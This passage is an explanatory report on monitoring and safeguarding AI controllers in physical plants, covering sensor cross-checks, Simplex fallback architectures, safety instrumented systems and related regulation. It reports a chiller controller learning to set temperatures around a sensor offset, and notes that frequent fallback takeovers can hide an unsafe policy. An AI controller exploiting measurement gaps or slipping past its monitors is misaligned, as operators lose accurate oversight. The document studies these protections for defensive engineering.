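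This is a sensible way to choose actions, but all ten networks learn from the same sensors. At one site, the thermometers inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F so that the pipe thermometer showed 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, which it is if the pipe thermometer is right. But if that thermometer reads 2 °F too low, the water is above the limit, and all ten networks will still predict that it is within the limit. A third, independent thermometer would show which reading is right. A combined design should report such a disagreement between sensors before the model learns to work around it.

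In three-month trials at two sites, the AI controller used about 9% and 13% less energy than a rule-based one. The two controllers alternated daily, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. This is better evidence than the roughly 30% saving in Google's data centres, which Gamble and Gao measured against performance before the AI took over. The AI stayed within its limits about as often as the rule-based controller did. Neither publication shows how many dangerous actions the uncertainty estimate stopped, and Luo and colleagues write that the experiments were too short to measure each safeguard's effect.

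It is also unclear how far the method spread. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from the buildings as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public description would also fit another kind of predictive controller. Luo and colleagues, however, say their core algorithm was similar to the one in that system.

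Later work has developed the individual safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a system that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions the AI proposes. This reduced temperature violations much more than penalising them in the reward did. DCVerse also tests new controllers in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the particular data centre, before they go live. Other production sites have also used learned cooling control, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% at one of them.

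Most of these publications emphasise energy, and even the energy figures are hard to compare. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. It adds that the industry still cites Google's 2016 figure of up to 40%, which critics have faulted as neither peer-reviewed nor reproducible.

Phaidra (2026) announced in March that its reinforcement-learning agent controls liquid cooling for AI computers at the cloud company CoreWeave, which is extending the agent to the rest of its liquid-cooled fleet. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms up, which takes 3 to 5 minutes. The agent responds to the computers' power use instead, in under 10 seconds. In live tests, temperature overshoots were 75% to 80% smaller than with well-tuned conventional control.

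The announcement doesn't describe how anyone monitors the agent, and the agent's speed depends on the power reading. Suppose that reading freezes at 40 kilowatts while a rack of computers, cooled by 2 litres of water a second, draws 120. At 40 kilowatts the water would warm by about 5 °C, but it warms by about 14 °C. An energy balance would reveal the error, but only after the coolant's delay of several minutes. A separate meter on the rack's electricity supply would reveal it within seconds.

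## What must happen after an alarm

An alarm protects the tank only if someone or something acts on it before the water reaches the top. The response could come from an operator, a fallback controller or an automatic shutdown. The choice depends first on how much time there is to respond.

### Process safety time

EEMUA's *Process Safety Time* defines this interval as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act. For the tank with the frozen gauge it is about 67 minutes. Three steps have to fit into it:

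detection + decision + physical response < process safety time

The mass-balance test detects the frozen gauge in the third minute. If an operator then takes 10 minutes to decide what to do and 15 to reach the site and close the inlet by hand, the inflow stops after 28 minutes, with the water at about 3.84 metres.

The float switch at 4.5 metres doesn't respond until minute 50. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade publication, divides process safety time into the time before the trip setting is reached and the time left after it. Here, about 17 minutes are left before the tank overflows, but the same operator needs 25 to close the valve. The balance alarm can therefore go to a person, but the float switch has to close a valve automatically.

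Even 17 minutes is optimistic, because the surplus may exceed 10 litres a second. EEMUA notes that a safety system should be fast enough in the worst case, which here is a fully open inlet (50 litres a second) and a closed outlet. The level then rises 15 centimetres a minute and covers the last half metre in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A valve that takes a minute to close lets in another 1.5 cubic metres, which raises the level by 7.5 centimetres, so there is still room.

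Cenosco's *Verifying SIF Response Time*, a software vendor's handbook, calculates the total response time by adding the times of the slowest sensor, the slowest logic unit and the slowest valve or other final device. Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time* gives a rule of thumb that the response should finish within half the time available, which would be 100 seconds for the tank. The one-minute valve meets this target when new. But Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, warns that wear and fouling slow safety equipment, so engineers should choose a valve that will still be fast enough at the end of its service period.

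Some equipment can be damaged before anyone could respond to an alarm. Connecting a generator to the grid while the two are out of step can damage the generator within milliseconds, so a monitor that measures the result can only record the damage. Power engineers use a relay that compares the voltages on both sides of the switch and keeps the switch open until the voltages match. An AI controller that operates such a switch needs the same kind of check between its commands and the equipment. Faults that don't come from a command, such as short circuits, require a fuse or circuit breaker that acts automatically.

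### The Simplex architecture

A second controller usually handles alarms that need a response sooner than an operator's half-hour but not within a relay's milliseconds. In runtime assurance, software watches a learned controller as it runs and hands control to a trusted backup when necessary. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that this requires a backup and a switching condition as well as an alarm.

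The best-known design is the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can prove always works and a slow one that is proven. A simple program checks the fast one's list, and if the list is late or out of order, the slow program does the sorting.

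A plant is harder, because nobody can check an inflow command against a correct answer. Sha's solution is to check something else, namely whether the plant could still recover after the command. The steps are:

1. The AI controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state of the plant at the next check if the command goes through.
3. If the fallback controller could keep the plant safe from that state, the monitor passes the command on.
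4. If not, the fallback controller takes over now, from a state that the previous check had already found to be recoverable.

In symbols, R is the recoverable region, meaning all the states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits. The AI controller stays in charge as long as

x′ ∈ R

where x′ is the predicted state. The condition concerns the plant, so the monitor doesn't need to know how the AI works or why it chose the command.

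To prevent an overflow, the tank's fallback only has to close the inlet valve. The water can rise up to 7.5 centimetres while the valve closes, so the upper edge of R is at 4.925 metres. If the monitor checks once a minute, the water can rise another 15 centimetres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the fallback at 4.775 metres. If it checks only when the AI controller acts, every three minutes, the limit falls to 4.475 metres.

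A threshold of 5.0 metres would trigger the alarm too late, because the water would already be at the brim. Even if the monitor reacted instantly, another 1.5 cubic metres would spill while the valve closed. *Learning When to Act* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a different system. Its switching threshold is below the point where the backup controller reaches its maximum output, so the backup has full authority when it takes over.

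The region also has a lower edge, because the tank must not run dry. At peak demand, customers take 48 litres a second, and the fallback can raise the level by only 0.6 centimetres a minute even with the inlet fully open. A low-level threshold that is adequate at night may be far too low before the morning peak.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is complex and efficient, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller doesn't have to fly as well as the normal one, but engineers have to know the conditions under which it works.

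### A test on a learned controller

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system built for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. The monitor makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, and the fallback is a simple geometric steering rule. The researchers calculated the recoverable region beforehand with a simplified model of the robot's motion.

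In 4,000 simulated runs with that same model, predicting one step ahead was enough, and the robot never left its 1-metre margin. They then drove the real robot in circles and injected faults at random. The table adds up the results for three circle sizes and three fallback arrangements:

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Fallback takeovers | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
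|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The real robot has dynamics that the simplified model leaves out, so a prediction that was early enough for the model came too late for the robot. The same would happen at the tank if engineers assumed that the valve closes instantly. Looking further ahead solved the robot's problem, but the researchers found how far by experiment, not by proof.

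A neural network then drove the robot around an urban track. It had learned to steer from recordings of a human driver. The monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs, the fallback took over about once per run, excluding the start and end of the track, and never for more than 1.05 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Across more than 81,000 decisions in the circle tests, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

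This is good evidence that the switching logic is fast enough and that a margin for model error is essential, but three runs are much weaker evidence of how often a learned controller would defeat that logic. A gas plant also has far more variables than a robot on a path, so its recoverable region is much harder to calculate.

Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, write that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't consider a deadline for correcting an unsafe course. A deadline matters because a fallback that lowers the water level in a tank has to do so before the tank overflows.

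### When the fallback has the same fault

Switching controllers fixes a fault in the AI but may do nothing about a fault in the plant. If the tank's gauge has frozen at 3.0 metres and the fallback is set to hold 3.0 metres, it calculates no error and leaves the inflow where it is, so the tank still overflows after 67 minutes. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a similar problem in robots, where a safety filter uses the same corrupted camera images as the planner it is supposed to check.

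Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, separated the neural network from its monitor and fallback more thoroughly than most. On a small rover, they ran the network in one virtual machine and the monitor and fallback in another, which had no internet connection. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the second virtual machine ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. But both virtual machines relied on the same laser scanner for distances, so a plausible false reading could have misled both.

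Actuators cause the same problem. A stuck inlet valve ignores the fallback as completely as it ignores the AI. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes this point about software updates, noting that restoring an earlier policy can't reverse a mechanical fault. The response therefore has to match the fault:

| Alarm at the tank | Would the fallback controller help? | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input, but level and flows agree | Probably not needed | Find the cause while the AI stays in control |
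| Running model differs from the approved version | Yes | Fallback takes over |
| Gauge and pressure sensor disagree | Only if it uses the accurate one | Match inflow to metered outflow and measure the depth by hand |
| Inlet valve stuck open | No | Close a separate shut-off valve |
| Water at the float switch | Nobody has time to find out | Shut-off valve closes automatically |

Matching the flows in the third row keeps the level where it is, whichever instrument is right, as long as the flow meters work.

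### Safety instrumented systems

The last two rows need equipment that depends on neither controller. The process industries use a safety instrumented system for this. At the tank, it would consist of the float switch, a small logic unit and a shut-off valve upstream of the ordinary inlet valve. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the first part of IEC 61511, sets requirements for specifying, designing, installing, operating and maintaining such systems.

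Under IEC 61511, a company must keep its ordinary control system independent enough that its failures can't compromise the safety function, unless it applies the standard's strict rules to the whole control system. Sharing a device between the safety and control systems needs particular justification. If the tank's float switch also supplied the AI controller's level reading, one failure could cause an overfill and disable the protection against it. Nuclear rules can be stricter. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* notes that Canadian regulation requires complete separation between the two systems in nuclear power plants.

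The system is one of several layers. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* reproduces the standard's diagram, which runs from process design through the control system, alarms and operators, and automatic protection to mitigation and emergency response. An AI controller belongs to the control layer. If engineers leave the layers outside it unchanged, as Yokogawa did with the interlocks at Fadhili, they don't have to prove the AI safe before relying on the shutdown.

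A tank whose only hazard is overflow needs almost no other monitoring, but four other situations require more.

The first is slow damage, such as the wear on a compressor that starts too often. Nothing crosses a trip setting, so nothing trips.

Safety systems act on dangerous conditions, so they also miss poor product, such as butadiene that is slightly too impure to sell. At the tank, an AI controller might keep the level high and replace very little of the water each day. The chlorine would gradually decay, but the float switch wouldn't trip because the water wouldn't reach it.

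Some hazards have no sensor in the safety system because nobody thought of them or could measure them. For example, if the AI controller offsets a leak with extra inflow, the leak could wash soil from under the tank's foundations without ever triggering the float switch.

The remaining situation is repeated trips. Suppose the safety system fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and its designers expected the plant to need it once in 20 years. The tank would then overflow about once in 2,000 years. If the AI controller raises the level to the switch every year, the tank would overflow about once in 100 years, even though the safety system hasn't changed. The level returns to normal after each trip, so the plant looks healthy unless somebody counts the trips and investigates their causes. The safety system can also be out of order without anybody knowing, as the high-level switch at Buncefield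 was.

### Risks of the response

A shutdown has its own hazards. When the float switch closes the inlet at 4.5 metres, the tank holds 90 cubic metres. That lasts 75 minutes at ordinary demand but only 31 at the morning peak, after which customers and fire hydrants have no water. In other plants the danger is more immediate. Stopping the cooling of a reactor that generates its own heat can cause the accident the shutdown was meant to prevent. Engineers have to define the safe state for each operating mode, which is sometimes reduced operation instead of a stop. Needless stops also wear out equipment, which is another reason to reserve automatic shutdowns for signals with very few false alarms.

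A fallback controller can become unsuitable while the AI is in charge. Its settings may date from before a new pump or a change in demand. PID controllers can also cause trouble because they add up past errors. Suppose the fallback has a target of 3.0 metres and keeps calculating in the background while the AI holds the level at 2.5 metres for eight hours, so that it accumulates 240 metre-minutes of error. When it takes over, it could open the inlet fully and keep it open. With 50 litres a second entering and 20 leaving, the tank would overflow after 28 minutes, before the fallback had cancelled even a tenth of the accumulated error. The standard remedy is to make the idle controller track the valve's actual position, so that it starts from there when it takes over.

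The hotel cooling system in *From Data to Valves* smooths the change in another way. Software limits each valve movement to 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, measured from the last command carried out, whoever issued it. This prevents a jolt when control changes hands, but a valve then needs 50 minutes to go from fully open to closed. That delay is harmless in a hotel room, but an emergency trip has to bypass such a limit because 50 minutes is far too slow for a tank with 17 minutes left.

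The best way to test a fallback is to use it regularly. In the chiller trials, the AI and the rule-based fallback alternated daily, so the fallback had always run recently. This was useful because, when the AI could find no safe action, it handed control back to the fallback, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*.

Operators also need practice at manual control. At Yokkaichi, they used to adjust the valves nearly 100 times a day. After years of AI control, some of the people on shift may never have done it for a full day. The plant hasn't reported this problem, but it is predictable. CISA and its partner agencies recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. Scheduled shifts under manual or fallback control would keep both skills and settings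 current, but would use some extra steam.

### Returning the AI controller to service

Smolka and Stoller describe how the fallback stayed in control after a switch in earlier Simplex designs. Newer designs usually hand control back automatically, which makes rapid switching back and forth the main danger. *Physical AI* (2026) includes rules for returning control among the basic requirements for safe switching.

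One rule is to use different thresholds for taking control from the AI and for returning it. Nesti and colleagues tested a neural network that balanced a pendulum on a motor-driven arm. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor calculated an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The fallback took over at 1, and the network got control back only when the index fell below 0.1. Another rule is to require a minimum time under the fallback. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) includes this in its switching condition. At the tank, the fallback might take over at 4.775 metres and keep control until the level has been below 3.5 metres for half an hour.

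Returning control to the AI automatically suits a disturbance that passes, such as a push to the pendulum. It is dangerous when the AI is faulty, because the fallback can rescue the plant every hour without anyone noticing the fault. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe policy, and that raising alarm thresholds just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. A simple protection is to lock out the AI after, say, the second takeover in a day. The rover's rule was stricter. A person had to acknowledge each safety stop before the neural network could drive again.

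For a plant, reasonable conditions for ending a lockout are:

1. Engineers have found the cause and can reproduce the fault from the logs or in a simulator.
2. The repaired controller handles that fault and similar ones correctly in the simulator.
3. The level and other plant variables are well inside the recoverable region, and independent instruments agree.
4. The running model matches the approved version, and the fallback and the safety system have passed a test since the last change.
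5. A named person who is responsible for the plant approves the return.

A quiet trial period can't replace the first two conditions. If a fault appears about once in six months, the chance of a week without it is about 96% even if nobody has repaired anything. The fourth condition matters because a repair often changes more than the model. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends that any change to the policy, the monitor or the backup be followed by a joint check of detection errors, response delays and the ability to recover.

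*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for the decision. The test looks for conditions in which a controller starts to fail, such as sensor noise or delays, and estimates its probability of failure over a specified mix of normal and stressful operation. It approves the controller if the estimate plus a safety margin is at most 5%, and rejects it if the estimate alone is above 5%. In between, the conventional fallback stays in charge. In simulations of papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman plant, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative.

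That is a real improvement, but about one in 23 approved controllers was still unsafe. The method's guarantee also assumes that the new controller resembles those used to calibrate the test, and a controller that engineers have just repaired after an incident may not. The test is therefore more useful for rejecting a controller than as the sole basis for returning one to service.

The return to AI control can be gradual. In the hotel system, a unit leaves shadow mode after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or when an operator decides, and it goes back automatically if the measured rate reaches 60%. Those limits may be tolerable for room comfort but would be far too loose for a hazard. The controller has so far run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, so the automatic switch back has not been tested on live equipment. *LC-Opt* recommends starting with supervised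 control of a non-critical part of the site. The tank has no such part, so the AI could start during quiet hours instead, controlling the inflow on a weekday afternoon with the level between 2.5 and 3.5 metres and an operator beside the valve.

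## What official guidance, standards and law ask for

Regulators and standards bodies ask plant operators to monitor AI models far more often than they ask for independent measurements of the process. Among the documents on AI covered here, only the joint guidance by CISA and its partner agencies recommends checking an AI against other sensors, and none requires it. IEC 61511 comes closest to requiring it, but that standard covers the safety system, not the monitoring of an AI controller.

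### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is about machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology.

The agencies ask operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log the model's inputs and outputs, and track its performance. The log should distinguish the AI from people and ordinary programs.

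For the plant, the guidance calls for safe operating bounds on devices. Where an AI actively updates control logic, the guidance suggests "safety thresholds, alternative sensor output, or state changes" as points where a person can step in. It also recommends that staff practise checking the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses, and that operators set thresholds for returning to control without AI.

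The table applies this advice to the tank whose gauge reads 1.6 metres too low:

| Recommendation | At the tank | Would it expose the faulty gauge? |
|---|---|---|
| Log inputs and outputs | A record of the level reading and the setpoint | No, the log contains the false level |
| Track performance | Pumping cost per cubic metre | No, the cost looks normal |
| Set safe operating bounds | An alarm at 4.5 metres | Not if the alarm uses the same gauge |
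| Use alternative sensor output | A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank | Yes |
| Train staff to check with other sensors | An operator measures the depth by hand | Yes, once somebody checks |
| Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control | The fallback takes over if the AI performs badly | No, the AI seems to perform well |

Only the two recommendations that involve another sensor would expose the fault, and they are loosely worded. Alternative sensor output is one of three options, so an operator could follow the advice with safety thresholds alone. The agencies also don't specify how separate the other sensor has to be, so a second gauge on the same power supply and network would meet the recommendations.

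The agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can grow unnoticed when an AI influences control directly, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. But the controller in the Darmstadt heating network makes 480 decisions a day, and nobody could review each one carefully. In practice a person can step in only when some measurement crosses a threshold, so human oversight depends on that measurement being right.

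The guidance includes one worked example of monitoring, which avoids this difficulty. The AI in the example predicts when equipment will need maintenance. It can read plant data but can't change anything, and a statistical test checks its predictions for outliers. The example also includes dashboards, an audit trail, network controls and regular test attacks on the system.

Suppose such a model usually predicts that the tank's inlet pump can run for another 80 to 100 days. A bearing is failing, but the vibration sensor has come loose, so the model still predicts 90 days and the test finds no outlier. The worked example has no check on the equipment itself. A technician who listened to the pump might hear the fault, and the training advice elsewhere in the guidance would encourage that.

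The guidance also gives a fictional business case for using AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only operational risk the example lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure would usually be worse, and the example would be more useful if it included that risk.

The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This suits a maintenance model, whose predictions go to a person. An AI controller outside the network needs a route back in to deliver its setpoints, so an operator who wants AI control has to depart from the preferred design or run the controller inside the network.

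Some of the most practical advice is for operators to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to explain the AI features in a product and set out when the operator can switch them off. The supplier should also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. An operator could use the same contract to demand access to the AI's logs, which are needed to compare the inputs the AI received with the plant's own records.

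All of this is voluntary, according to the guidance's disclaimer. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. They instead list standards from the European body ETSI on the security of AI systems and their data supply chains. These standards are useful against an intruder but would not help with a jammed gauge.

### NIST's planned profile for critical infrastructure

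NIST has a general framework for managing AI risks, and it publishes profiles that adapt the framework to particular uses. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note dated 7 April, announced a profile for critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers.

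The note lists the kinds of AI system the profile might cover and features that would make each more trustworthy. Plant-monitoring systems, for example, should resist malicious inputs and be monitored for changes that take them outside the conditions they were verified for. Optimisation systems should lose performance gradually and visibly when conditions worsen, and alert human supervisors. The profile will also address the need for predictable behaviour and fail-safe operation.

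The note doesn't mention measuring the process independently. A check on verified conditions would not replace independent measurement, because a plausible false reading would pass the check. The nearest item on the list is a robot or vehicle with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and a predictable fail-safe controller. The redundant safety systems could include separate sensors, but Sheh and Stanley do not specify this. If all the robot's sensors feed the same AI, they make its picture of the world more reliable but don't give anyone outside the AI a way to check it.

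The omission is only weak evidence about the final profile, since the note is a short list of aims. NIST's report on monitoring deployed systems, AI 800-4, is much longer and also leaves out physical equipment. On the web page for its *Concept Note*, NIST invites operators and suppliers to join a community of interest and give feedback. ANSI, the US standards institute, still described the profile as in development on its blog in September 2026. Operators therefore have time to ask for independent measurement, although a profile of a voluntary framework could only recommend it.

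### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The tank in a public water network is part of the water supply, and a large data centre could be critical digital infrastructure. Annex III does not list refineries or chemical plants, but AI in one could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment.

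It is less clear whether the tank's AI controller would count as a safety component. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, a component of a regulated product qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure could endanger them. A controller that can make a tank overflow seems to meet the second condition.

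But an explanatory, non-binding recital in the 2024 Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people and that the infrastructure can function without. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure. Under that description, the high-risk rules would cover an AI that monitors the tank but might not cover the AI that fills it.

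The European Commission published draft guidelines on these classifications on 19 May 2026. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company's duties depend on whether it is the provider, which generally develops the system, or the deployer, which uses it. The provider has to manage the product's risks, document it and declare that it conforms to the Act before putting it into service.

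A company can also become a provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. A water company that builds an agent on a commercial language model to shut off burst mains could therefore take on all these duties itself. The Act also applies to providers established outside the EU if they place systems on the EU market, a rule reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

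The 2024 text includes four duties that matter most for monitoring:

1. The provider must build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its life.
2. The provider must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and bring it to a stop in a safe state.
3. The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale.
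4. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it according to the provider's instructions, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

None of these four duties explicitly requires an independent measurement. The companies could fulfil all of them at the tank with the faulty gauge, and the operator would still have no reason to stop the controller.

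The Act allows such a measurement but does not require it. A provider that studies the risks of a tank controller might well conclude that it needs a second level sensor, and the provider's instructions could require the deployer to install one. The Act also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust. These choices are left to the provider, so an assessor could not reject a system under the Act merely because it lacks a separate sensor.

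The rule on keeping logs also leaves out the plant's alarm records. An EU operator that stored alarm records for only two months, about as long as the Petromidia refinery did, could keep six months of AI logs but have no alarm records to compare with the first four months.

### When the EU rules apply

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and set these dates for the high-risk rules:

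| Use of the AI | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure, and other uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, and AI systems that are themselves such products (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but moved it partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows one of the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one of these standards had appeared, on the provider's quality management, and that the others were still under development. A later standard could turn the general duty to manage risks into specific advice on sensors. The new dates are fixed, so a late standard alone will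 not move them again.

According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in service before the relevant date must meet the high-risk requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. A private water company could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting those requirements. If the company retrained the controller every day, as Luo and colleagues did with their chiller controller, its behaviour could change a great deal while its design stayed the same. Whether that would count as a significant change is likely to be disputed.

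The Omnibus also removed AI embedded in products under the EU's Machinery Regulation from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says legislators wanted to avoid overlap between the two laws. A compressor with a built-in AI safety function might therefore come under machinery law, while similar software that protects a whole gas network could come under the AI Act. An operator who buys both would have to check two sets of rules.

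### Functional-safety standards for AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as the float switch and shut-off valve at the tank. In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject, TR 5469. It discusses using AI inside a safety function, using ordinary safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to design safety functions.

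In the tank example, an ordinary safety function, the separate safety instrumented system, protects equipment that an AI controls. TR 5469 also distinguishes AI that can indirectly affect a safety function from AI that is separated from it well enough to have no effect. The tank's controller probably has an indirect effect, because it can cause repeated trips.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which gives information but contains no requirements, so it cannot oblige anyone to install an independent sensor. ISO and IEC planned to follow it with a technical specification, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A company can agree to meet a specification's requirements, for instance in a contract, but a specification does not automatically become law.

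Companies can already obtain certification under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to ANSI, it covers how an organisation manages AI, including documentation, monitoring and improvement. A certificate is evidence that a water company has procedures for its AI, but not that anyone has compared the tank's gauge with a second instrument.

### A proposal for the electricity sector

Power companies in North America must follow reliability standards from NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the security of computer systems that can affect the grid. Rana argues in *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* that no mandatory standard covers the integrity of an AI model, attacks designed to mislead it, the detection of drift, or the influence of its output on operators.

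Rana's proposed remedy, published in April 2026, is the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E). It has 111 controls in 11 risk areas and is meant to supplement the CIP standards. If Rana is right about the gap, a utility could pass a CIP audit without showing that its AI influences the grid safely. The audit might establish who can log in to the computer that runs a generator's controller, but not whether the controller acts on a true reading of the grid's frequency.

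The gap may be narrower than Rana suggests. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) says the CIP standards require strict control over access and changes to any system that can reach the grid's critical computers. Replacing an AI model on such a system without approval could therefore break an existing rule. The article adds that these obligations may be hard to meet when a model changes often. The standards still don't require anyone to test whether an approved model has become less accurate.

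Rana's four gaps concern the model and the people who use it. His summary of AAIGF-E does not mention independent measurement of the grid or report a trial at a utility. Rana offers advisory work on the framework, so he has an interest in utilities accepting that these gaps exist. AAIGF-E is so far one researcher's proposal, and a utility that adopts it would still have to decide which grid measurements to compare with the model's.

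According to Mondaq, no US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. The Arizona commission asked electricity, gas and water companies about their use of AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, but not in direct control of equipment.

Regulators have also not settled how they would treat an AI whose decision breaches NERC's reliability standards. The company could face the same penalties as for a human decision, and NERC can penalise even unintentional breaches. This gives companies a financial reason to measure what the AI does to the grid, even though no rule specifies which instruments to use.

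Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed good-practice guidance on how companies can gain justified confidence in their AI systems, and asked for comments, in *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*. Good-practice guidance is weaker than a licence condition, but engineers can use the consultation to ask that the guidance explicitly call for a second sensor.
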